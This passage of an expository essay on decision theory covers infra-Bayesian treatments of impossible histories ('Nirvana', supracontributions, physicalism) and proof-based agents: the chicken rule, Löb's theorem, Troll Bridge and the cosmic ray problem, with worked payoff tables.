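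Crossing out impossible cases therefore also works in transparent Newcomb if the designer crosses out combinations of policies and histories. But the agent must then treat its policy as a fact about the world that holds from the beginning. Appel proves that a sufficiently well-behaved model always produces a pseudocausal problem if the agent influences the world only by acting, one step at a time.

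### Hypotheses without Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel had already shown in 2020 that Nirvana is optional. Their Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 translate between hypotheses with Nirvana and hypotheses without it. Like the Maximin UDT theorem, both use belief functions.

For pseudocausal problems, Theorem 3.1 starts with a hypothesis without Nirvana and adds Nirvana wherever a possibility fits the agent's policy only up to some point. From there, the history continues with the agent's next action and then Nirvana. The result is a causal hypothesis, meaning one that comes from a set of environments that respond to every action. Removing every possibility that gives Nirvana a positive probability returns the original hypothesis exactly. Theorem 3.2 does the same for acausal problems, using surmeasures to track infinitesimal chances of Nirvana.

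A further result shows that Nirvana does not affect the value of any policy. Two hypotheses give every policy the same worst-case value under every utility function if and only if they are identical once Nirvana is removed from both. The designer can therefore work directly with belief functions that contain no imaginary reward.

What the designer loses is the ability to describe the hypothesis as a set of ordinary environments. Counterfactual mugging shows why. Without Nirvana, the belief function is:

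- **Pay:** The agent loses $100 on heads and receives $1,000,000 on tails.
- **Refuse:** The agent receives nothing in either case.

No set of ordinary environments can produce this belief function. Any environment in such a set would have to pay $1,000,000 on tails to an agent that would have paid on heads. Since an ordinary environment responds only to the history so far, it would also pay $1,000,000 on tails to an agent that would have refused. But under the belief function, an agent that would have refused never gets the money.

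Nirvana closes this gap. An environment that pays refusers on tails can send them to Nirvana on heads, and Murphy then never chooses that environment for them.

Kosoy and Appel leave the choice between the two descriptions to philosophical taste. Without Nirvana, the belief function specifies only which outcomes are consistent with each policy, not how the world responds to individual actions. Adding Nirvana gives the hypothesis the usual form in reinforcement learning.

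### Probabilities that add up to less than one

Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* (2025) lets probability disappear when the agent contradicts a prediction. This removes the imaginary reward but keeps a response to every action.

A *contribution* θ assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. Gelb interprets the missing amount as the probability of a logical contradiction. Outcomes have losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities, and the expected loss of a contribution is

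E[L] = the sum of θ(x) × L(x) over all outcomes x.

The missing probability does not appear in this sum, so it adds no loss.

A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains zero and every contribution smaller than any of its members. Murphy picks the member with the highest expected loss. Adding smaller contributions never changes this maximum, because removing probability cannot increase the expected loss. Bottom is the set containing only zero, so its expected loss is zero.

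Gelb calls these sets "fuzzy" because a probability distribution can partly belong to one. Its degree of membership is the largest number p for which the set contains p times the distribution. A distribution that fully belongs has degree 1, as in an ordinary set.

Gelb uses these sets in a model called a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts in a world whose state it can't fully see. Gelb's version has six parts:

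- a set of states S
- a supracontribution Θ₀ over the initial state
- a set of actions A
- a set of observations O
- a transition rule T, which takes a state and an action and returns a supracontribution over the next state
- a map B from each state to the observation it produces

For a problem with a predictor, each state contains the policy that the predictor expects and the observations so far. Murphy can choose any predicted policy at the start. If the agent's action matches this policy, T returns the next observation with the probabilities that the problem specifies. Otherwise, T returns bottom. Murphy chooses a new prediction after each round.

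XOR blackmail is an example of how probability disappears. The chance of termites is 1%. Termite damage has a loss of 1, paying the blackmailer has a loss of 0.001, and having no termites and paying nothing has a loss of 0.

If the blackmailer correctly expects the owner to pay, the letter arrives when there are no termites. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If the blackmailer expects the same owner to refuse, the letter arrives only when there are termites. The owner then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so the 1% chance of termites drops out of the calculation, leaving the 99% chance in which the owner loses nothing.

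If the blackmailer correctly expects the owner to refuse, the owner loses $1,000,000 in 1% of cases, for an expected loss of 0.01 (in millions of dollars). If the blackmailer expects the owner to pay, the letter arrives whenever there are no termites, but this 99% disappears because the owner refuses. That leaves the 1% chance of termites and no letter, so the expected loss is again 0.01.

| Owner's policy | Blackmailer expects payment | Blackmailer expects refusal | Worst-case loss |
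|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Refusing has the lower worst-case loss, so the agent refuses. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would reverse this decision. If the owner refused when the blackmailer expected payment, the rescaled probabilities would make termites appear certain, with a loss of 1. The worst-case loss for refusing would then rise to 1, and the agent would pay the blackmailer.

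Although Nirvana is no longer a state in this model, a contradiction still has the best possible score. If the utility of an outcome is 1 minus its loss, then

1 − Σ θ(x)L(x) = Σ θ(x)(1 − L(x)) + (1 − Σ θ(x)).

The first term on the right is the expected utility from the remaining outcomes. The second is the missing probability multiplied by a utility of 1. Their sum is the value that the 1-update gives, so Gelb's formalism produces the same payoff by leaving the missing outcomes out of a sum of losses.

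The position of zero on the loss scale therefore matters. With ordinary probabilities, a designer can replace every loss L with (1 + L)/2 without changing any decision. In Gelb's formalism, the same change makes contradictions more attractive, because the best real outcome now has a loss of 0.5 and a contradiction still has a loss of 0. Shrinking the real rewards to strengthen a bounded Nirvana has the same effect.

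A designer who removes Nirvana can no longer express a hypothesis as a set of things that respond to actions, but the formalism restores this ability. Gelb defines a *semi-environment*, which is an ordinary environment except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1. It responds to every history and action with a contribution over the next observation. A hypothesis can then be a set of semi-environments, none of which needs an imaginary reward.

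Kosoy gave this answer to the critical reader. In this version, the designer does not have to invent a transition to Nirvana, because the model assigns no probability to anything after a contradiction. But Kosoy considered this a detail and thought the reader had missed a more important point about learning.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

A later theory, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, comes closer still to ruling out the impossible cases. It describes agents with no fixed boundary between themselves and the world. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the physical world is running, including the agent's own.

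Kosoy explained to Filan that, under a given hypothesis, the universe runs a program if the physical world would depend on the program's output. An agent that knows its own source code can use this test to find itself in the world. For example, if a hypothesis describes different physical worlds depending on whether the agent's program raises its left or right hand on seeing a red room, then the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

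To decide, the agent has to consider what would follow if its program had a particular output. Kosoy's method keeps only the contributions that give every other output a probability of zero. It uses no imaginary state or explicit payoff.

The sets themselves still assign the best score to a contradiction. Suppose a hypothesis contains a distribution in which a program outputs 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. Assuming that the output is 0 rules out this distribution. But the set also includes every smaller contribution, and the one that keeps the 0.7 and drops the 0.3 remains. The missing 0.3 adds no loss. No other remaining contribution smaller than the original distribution has a higher expected loss, so the result is the same as with a 1-update.

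Kosoy has also said that the method fails if the agent has a single probability distribution over its own behaviour, because most policies it might assume it follows would then produce "Nirvana". Physicalism therefore removes the separate reward but keeps the principle behind it.

For an agent's own policy, this method needs a further restriction. The agent treats its output as its own choice only if the universe has also run its program at every earlier point in the remembered history, and only if the remembered actions are ones it would have taken. Kosoy told Filan that without this restriction, an agent could not trust its memories, because someone might be simulating it with false ones, and so it could not learn.

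This restriction leads to different choices than updateless decision theory does. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box after either button. An updateless agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might take both boxes, because it does not regard the version that pressed the other button as really itself and so considers that version's behaviour unpredictable.

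Physicalist agents do better than ordinary infra-Bayesian agents on at least one acausal problem. Kosoy says that a physicalist agent takes one box in a straightforward repeated version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Pseudocausality is therefore not quite the right limit on what physicalist agents can handle.

Physicalism also requires an agent's preferences to satisfy the *monotonicity principle*, under which running an additional program can never make things worse. An agent could not, for example, prefer that the universe not run a program that amounts to a person suffering. According to Kosoy, an agent using the bridge transform can never be certain that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal it. An agent that assumes the worst would therefore assume that an unwanted program is running no matter what it did. Kosoy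 calls this restriction the most controversial part of the theory, and Gelb's formalism does not have it.

### How far the replies answer the objection

The replies show that assigning the payoff is part of ruling out impossible cases, rather than an alternative to it. An agent that reasons from the worst case needs some value for the probability it has ruled out, and only the highest value keeps that probability from affecting the minimum. The example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 supports the same choice without mentioning a predictor. To this extent, the payoff arises in the way the critical reader asked for.

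The payoff still doesn't explain why an agent should one-box. The designer tells the agent which histories are possible, and the agent then conditions on its own action. A defender of causal decision theory could accept everything about bottom and still object to this conditioning, since taking one box does not cause the money to be there. The Nirvana version avoids this objection within each environment, but only by including the imaginary reward. The translation theorems cannot settle which version describes the decision correctly, because they show that both give every policy the same value.

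Kosoy mainly answered that infra-Bayesianism should be judged by what an agent can learn. The usual comparison between causal and evidential theories assumes that the agent already knows how its world works. But in repeated problems with predictors, an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward. Infra-Bayesian theory guarantees that an agent with suitable hypotheses reaches it if the problem is pseudocausal. By this standard, the payoff is useful because it lets a learner represent a predictor without modelling how the predictor works. The critical reader acknowledged that the emphasis on learning was a real insight.

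Kosoy and the reader continued to disagree about transparent Newcomb. Kosoy argued that we shouldn't expect an agent to follow a hypothesis after seeing something the hypothesis rules out. A learner has to abandon that hypothesis and rely on its others, so it can't also follow the abandoned hypothesis's plan for that situation. The reader thought learning agents should find a way to solve such problems. Kosoy replied that there is probably a theorem showing that they can't, but did not offer a proof.

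## Proof-based agents that take an action once it is proved impossible

Nine years before Kosoy and Appel introduced Nirvana, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov designed an agent that treats contradictions about itself in much the same way. Their agent knows its own source code and looks for mathematical proofs about what its actions lead to, without using probabilities or worst cases. If it proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action.

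Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, represents the world as a program U, whose output is the agent's utility. The agent is another program, A, which U runs as a subroutine, and A can read the code of both. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that can also express statements about programs. For each action a, the agent looks for a utility u such that PA proves

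A() = a → U() = u,

and then takes the action with the highest u. To avoid an endless search, the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether PA proves a given statement.

In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to predict the choice and fill the box, and again to compute the payoff. PA can prove from U's code alone that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,000. The designer doesn't have to tell A where the predictor's copy is, because the proofs cover every part of U that depends on A's output.

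### The five-and-ten problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses an even simpler choice to show what can go wrong and why agents need a theory of counterfactuals about their own actions. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10.

The difficulty comes from how formal logic treats "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. When the agent takes the $5, "the agent takes the $10" is false, so "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 0" and "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is a million" are both true.

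Suppose PA can prove that the agent takes the $5. PA can then also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. An agent that finds this proof before a proof that it yields $10 records a utility of 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, so it takes the $5. That choice makes the statement about the $10 true. Demski's *Spurious Counterfactuals* calls an unfairly low evaluation of an action a spurious counterfactual if it is provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

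So far, the mistake is only possible. Löb's theorem shows that some agents will certainly make it.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "PA proves φ" and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that it does. The theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it were provable (□φ → φ), then PA can prove φ itself. So PA proves □φ → φ only for statements that it also proves, even though □φ → φ asserts only that φ is true if PA proves it. If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

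A textbook from the Open Logic Project introduces the proof with a mock argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then both the conditional and its "if" part are true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. X is therefore true, so Santa Claus exists.

Arithmetic can define provability but not its own truth, so the real proof replaces "true" with "provable". Assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

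1. Construct a sentence ψ that PA proves to be equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. If PA proves ψ, it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify any proof that exists. It therefore proves φ. PA can carry out this argument itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. Together with the assumption, this gives PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ, and hence PA ⊢ □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give PA ⊢ φ.

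Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for researchers who study such agents, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. LaVictoire explains that the theorem shows, in a basic form, what happens when a program reasons about a world that its own output belongs to. In the five-and-ten problem, φ is "the agent takes the $5":

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then PA proves that the agent does not take the $10.
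3. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 0.
4. The agent finds this proof and records 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill.
5. The agent takes the $5.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ without the supposition in step 1. If PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent takes the $5.

Step 4 holds only for some agents. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) points out that the agent has to know it would find the spurious proof before the honest one. Without such a condition, the same reasoning could also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

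### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's remedy was to add a step before the search for utilities. The agent in Slepnev's post works as follows:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first step is the *chicken rule*, also called "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov worded it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity."

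If PA is sound, this rule never triggers. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false.

The rule also prevents the spurious proof about utilities. PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, the two statements would together prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the chicken rule excludes such a proof. The only utility the agent can find for each bill is the real one, so it takes the $10. By the same argument, it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

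The agent's action is still determined, and someone who assumes that PA is sound can work it out, as in the argument above. PA does not prove its own soundness, so it cannot prove which action the agent takes. Slepnev describes the determinism as "just out of the formal system's reach".

Benson-Tilsen shows that the chicken rule is equivalent to a payoff on an impossible history. In this model, the agent tests possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, it also proves every utility for that action, so the agent records whichever it tests first. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the utility tested first for each action and the actions' real utilities.

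In the choice between the two bills, with ties going to the $10, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it tests for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tests for the $5.

| First utility tested for the $5 | First utility tested for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| ∞ | 0 | $5 |
| ∞ | ∞ | $10 |

In the last row, the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking a bill yields infinite utility. Since neither bill does, PA could prove this only by proving that the agent will not take that bill. The agent would then assign the bill infinite utility and take it, which is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is guaranteed to take the best action, whatever the real payoffs are, only if it checks for infinite utility first, except that the highest possible utility, if there is one, works equally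 well. Nirvana's reward is likewise either infinite or the highest possible utility.

A maximin agent reasons about the worst case, so it ignores Nirvana, which Murphy never selects. The proof-based agent instead looks for the highest utility and would take any action that PA proved led to the infinite payoff. It still behaves well because a sound system cannot prove that the agent will not take an action if that proof would make the agent take it.

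Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities, because immediately taking any action the agent assigns probability zero may only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal.

### Modal decision theory

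Slepnev's later *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* drops the extra step and restates the agent in provability logic, in which □ is a basic symbol. The agent finds every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows" and takes the action paired with the outcome it likes best. Equivalently, it can check the outcomes from best to worst and take the action from the first proof it finds, or a default action if it finds none. This design is known as modal decision theory, modal UDT or proof-based decision theory.

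The chicken rule is still implicit. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take it. An action that leads to a contradiction when assumed therefore gets the highest utility, the same value that infra-Bayesianism assigns to bottom. This payoff follows from accepting every provable implication and choosing the most attractive one, so it doesn't have to be added to the agent's utility function.

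Unlike Slepnev's earlier agent, this one can find spurious proofs, but they do no harm. Suppose the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10 bill. PA can then prove that the agent takes the $10, and therefore that taking the $5 would also yield $10. The two bills look equally good, and the tie-break selects the $10. If ties went to the $5, the same spurious proof would make the agent take the $5 even though PA had proved that it does not. A sound system cannot contain such a proof. In general, the agent either gets the best available outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

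Researchers have proved that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome whenever PA can prove that the outcome depends only on the action taken, provided the agent reasons in a strong enough system. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that PA plus a sufficiently strong axiom about consistency is enough, and reports that Benja Fallenstein checked the result for agents with an explicit chicken rule. How strong the axiom must be depends on the problem. No single modal agent succeeds on all such problems, because for any given agent, a designer can write a problem that rewards every action except the one that agent takes.

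The chicken rule also has the side effect that, to evaluate an action it will not take, the agent has to consider a case in which arithmetic is inconsistent. In that case, PA "proves" that the agent will not take the action, and the chicken rule makes the agent take it. No such case exists if PA is consistent, but PA cannot rule it out because it cannot prove its own consistency. This matters if the payoff depends on the agent's reasons, but not for the two bills, because $5 is worth the same whatever makes the agent take it.

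### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem of this kind. Demski credits the mathematical results to Sam Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For a proof-based agent, the troll interprets a dumb reason as the agent's logic being inconsistent.

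| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility, and stays if it finds no useful proof. PA is consistent as far as anyone knows, so crossing would earn 10. The agent stays anyway, because it proves the statement φ, "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves φ.
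2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields something better than −10. PA therefore proves two different utilities for crossing, and from these it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves that crossing yields +10, since anything follows from a false assumption. It can verify that this proof exists and that an agent with such a proof crosses. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses.
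5. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it does not, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent's utility is −10.

Steps 2 to 5 derive φ from the assumption that PA proves φ. PA can carry out this derivation, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the agent stays.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. The agent also seems to treat its choice as if it controlled whether arithmetic is consistent. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its logic is consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

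Part of the proof depends on the details of the agent's code. A reader pointed out that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that the argument appears to work again if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its default.

Limiting the agent's reasoning doesn't avoid the problem either. In the original mathematical version, Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the risky action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, while the safe action yields 5. Eisenstat considers an agent that checks only proofs up to some length n. The proof that the risky action yields 0 is short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that the action yields 10 must be longer than n, so the agent never finds one. For the technical details, Demski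 refers readers to Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with such limits.

### Agents that weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities might be expected to cross, since it can accept a small risk of explosion. Demski gives a version in which it makes what looks like an outright mistake. The agent assigns probability zero to anything that its logic refutes, and it follows these rules:

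- If it assigns probability zero to crossing, it crosses.
- If it assigns probability zero to staying, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The first two rules are a probabilistic chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Suppose again that crossing provably yields −10, and that the agent crosses. The agent accepts the proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Higher expected utility therefore can't be its reason for crossing, so it must have assigned probability zero to crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

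Changing the payoffs hardly matters. If an explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile unless the chance of an explosion exceeded about 99.99999%. The agent still doesn't cross, because it considers an explosion certain if it does.

The troll targets the payoff on the impossible history. The chicken rule leads the agent to treat a refuted action as the most attractive one, assuming it will never collect the reward. But the agent must also work out what would happen in that history, and there the troll would blow up the bridge. The rule helps protect an agent from spurious proofs that lead it to reject the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, but it may also lead the agent to wrongly refuse to cross the bridge. Demski is unwilling to give up the rule, because such spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

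Probabilities do help with some other obstacles that Löb's theorem creates. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question used agents that had to prove their actions acceptable, and ran into serious difficulties with Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and the paper sketches positive results for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility. Probabilities don't help in Troll Bridge, because the agent treats the Löbian proof as conclusive and so has no uncertainty left.

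### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

One reader thought the proof-based agent's argument sounded sane when put differently. In that version, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The bridge would therefore explode, so the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. The player reasons that only weak players endanger their queen, that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player thus rejects a winning move because of what making it would suggest about them.

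The reader replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly reason this way. Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to expect more mistakes after a foolish-looking move, but not when the move looks foolish only because of those expected mistakes. Demski was willing to accept that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sound. That defence doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which can take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

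Demski also compares the agent to an evidential agent, since both add the action to what they know and work out what follows. The proof-based agent refuses to cross because crossing is evidence of inconsistency, just as the evidential agent refuses to pet a kitten because petting is evidence of a parasite.

Eisenstat locates the error in the step from the action to the proof search that produced it. This step is logically valid, but it runs from effect to cause. To find what an action would lead to in a causal model, one cuts the links between the action and its causes, then follows only its effects. Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of this operation. *A Possible Resolution To Spurious Counterfactuals* similarly argues that an agent should not infer the utility of a hypothetical choice from the fact that it made that choice.

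Other readers suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it found the harmful proof, or discard the proof afterwards. Demski objected that the proof is short and an agent's early beliefs are unreliable, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss the proof would also miss much else. Discarding conclusions can go wrong too. Suppose Omega rewards one particular action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers the scheme. An agent that discovers it and then forgets it is likely to be punished.

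Demski prefers an agent that learns its counterfactual expectations from experience. These expectations must match what happens when the agent takes the action, but they need not agree with everything its logic implies about actions it does not take. After crossing many similar bridges safely, such an agent could expect to cross this one safely. Its expectations could in principle disagree with a proof, although Demski argues that the agent would never actually see such a proof. Demski accepts this drawback because any agent whose expectations fully respect logical implication refuses to cross.

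### Exploration by logical-induction agents

To learn from experience, an agent must try every action, which agents usually do by exploring at random. Randomness was also suggested as an alternative to the chicken rule by a reader of Slepnev's 2011 post, who proposed imagining a small chance that any copy of the agent acts randomly, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev replied that this would work as intended only if the copies randomised together, which is unrealistic when they are separate agents. Exploration in transparent Newcomb likewise required the agent's coin to also affect what Omega puts in the box.

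Demski regards the chicken rule and random exploration as closely related. The chicken rule ensures that taking each action is consistent with the agent's logic, and exploration ensures that the agent has experience of taking each one. A troll can also punish exploration, because an agent that crosses to explore is not crossing because it is a good idea.

The best-known agents that combine exploration with logic use *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted and improves those probabilities over time. An agent that follows logical-inductor decision theory (LIDT) uses these probabilities to estimate the utility of each action, conditional on taking it. The agent also explores with a small probability ε, which keeps the estimates meaningful for actions it would otherwise never take.

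In Demski's version for exploring agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 in some round but crosses anyway. It did not cross for the payoff, so it crossed for a reason the troll punishes, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then applies as before.

Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an LIDT agent facing a long series of such bridges may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each time. Eventually, it notices the Löbian argument and stops. After that, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes each time, so its experience now supports the proof.

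An ordinary reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can also fail here. If it crosses only while exploring, every crossing ends in an explosion. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses on purpose, receives 10 and keeps crossing. Its behaviour depends on its initial expectations, whereas the logical agent stops crossing regardless of what it first expected.

### Infra-Bayesian agents and noisy actions

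An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to work out the consequences of an action from its own source code, because its hypotheses specify them. In one simple infra-Bayesian version of the troll bridge problem, an environment contains a hard-coded prediction of whether the agent will cross, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses despite a prediction that it won't.

| Agent's policy | Crossing hard-coded | Staying hard-coded | Worst case |
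|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, without Nirvana | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Stay, without Nirvana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross, with Nirvana | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Stay, with Nirvana | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

Without Nirvana, the agent stays off the bridge because of the explosion in an impossible history. Nirvana replaces that explosion with an infinite reward, so Murphy no longer selects that history and the agent crosses.

This removes the troll's threat by definition, which seems too easy if an agent can really cross by accident. A more realistic model makes the agent's actions noisy. As in the exploration model for transparent Newcomb, the agent forms an intention, and with probability ε it does the opposite. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without intending to. The explosion is now a real possibility with a probability of its own, and the agent can weigh it:

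- **Intending to cross:** (1 − ε) × 10 + ε × 0 = 10 − 10ε
- **Intending to stay:** (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (−10) = −10ε

Intending to cross is better than intending to stay by exactly 10 for every error rate ε. At a 1% error rate, intending to cross has a value of 9.9 and intending to stay has a value of −0.1. Accidental crossings happen when the agent intends to stay, so they lower the value of that intention.

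If the model recorded only actions, an agent that usually stayed would see that crossings end in explosions and conclude that crossing causes them, as the pessimistic reinforcement learner does. If the model also records intentions, the agent can learn separately what follows accidental and deliberate crossings.

This lets an infra-Bayesian agent cross the bridge but leaves open Demski's question about counterfactuals. The hypothesis already specifies what would happen if the agent intended to cross, while the proof-based agent fails because it has to derive this from its own code. The Löbian argument works only on agents that act on proofs about crossing, so an agent that can also reason about its own code still needs grounds for relying on the hypothesis instead of such proofs.

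## When agents pursue the contradiction

An infra-Bayesian agent uses its hypotheses to predict the consequences of its actions, and those hypotheses can also contain forecasts of the actions themselves. In most of the examples so far, Murphy could pick a possibility in which the agent acts as forecast, so the payoff for a contradiction never influenced the agent's choice. If every possibility in a hypothesis makes some action unlikely, Murphy cannot pick one in which that action was forecast. The agent may then choose that action for a payoff it will never receive.

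### The cosmic ray problem

The usual test case began as an objection to evidential decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an agent that can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of reversing the agent's choice, in which case it needs a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose an evidential agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. It reasons that if it took the $100, a cosmic ray would almost certainly be the cause, and it would end up $900 poorer. It therefore takes the $1, which makes its belief true, since only a cosmic ray ever leads it to take the $100. The same reasoning keeps the agent on the left-hand path that Demski and Garrabrant describe. A causal agent avoids this because it ignores correlations that its choice does not cause. If someone warns it that it only takes the $100 when a cosmic ray strikes, it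 takes the $100 anyway and proves the warning false.

Appel used a two-path version to test the 1-update, which gives a utility of 1 to every history that the agent's action rules out. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5. If a cosmic ray reverses the agent's choice, the utility is 0 whichever way it goes. Appel encoded the problem in three ways, and the agent's choice depends on the encoding.

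| What the agent's belief contains | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single forecast: left with probability 0.999, right because of a cosmic ray with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two certain outcomes: left without a cosmic ray, or right because of one | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two noisy intentions: to go left or to go right, each reversed by a cosmic ray with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

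With the single forecast, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent takes the better path, but the 0.5 never enters the calculation because the forecast contains no history in which the agent goes right on purpose. If the right-hand path led over a cliff, the agent would still value it at 0.999, because nearly all of that value comes from the forecast that it would go left.

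With two certain outcomes, Murphy can always pick the one that matches the agent's action. This gives 0.4 for going left and 0 for going right. The agent is correct to go left, because in this model going right always brings a cosmic ray.

Noisy intentions fit the original story best. If the agent goes right, Murphy picks the distribution in which the agent intended to go right, and the value is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005. The real value of the right-hand path now determines the result, and the small chance of a cosmic ray barely matters.

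An evidential agent can also use this model of noise, but it must assign a probability to each intention. It avoids the right-hand path only if it initially assigns a probability of less than about 0.4% to intending to go right. Below that level, cosmic rays cause more than a fifth of its imagined trips to the right, which brings their average value below 0.4. The 1-update has no such threshold when the set contains both intentions, because the agent does not weight them.

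### Defying a forecast

An agent *diagonalizes* when it takes an action because its own model predicts that it will not. The word comes from Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which constructs a sequence that differs from every sequence on a given list. Proof-based agents with the chicken rule diagonalize against proofs. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing random exploration with a similar rule, which makes an agent take a different action if it is too sure of the one it will take. Both rules apply only when an action is impossible or nearly so. The 1-update acts more gradually and starts well before that point.

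A formula shows how this works. Suppose a distribution gives an action probability p, and the agent's expected utility given that action is u. After a 1-update on the action, its value is

p × u + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − u).

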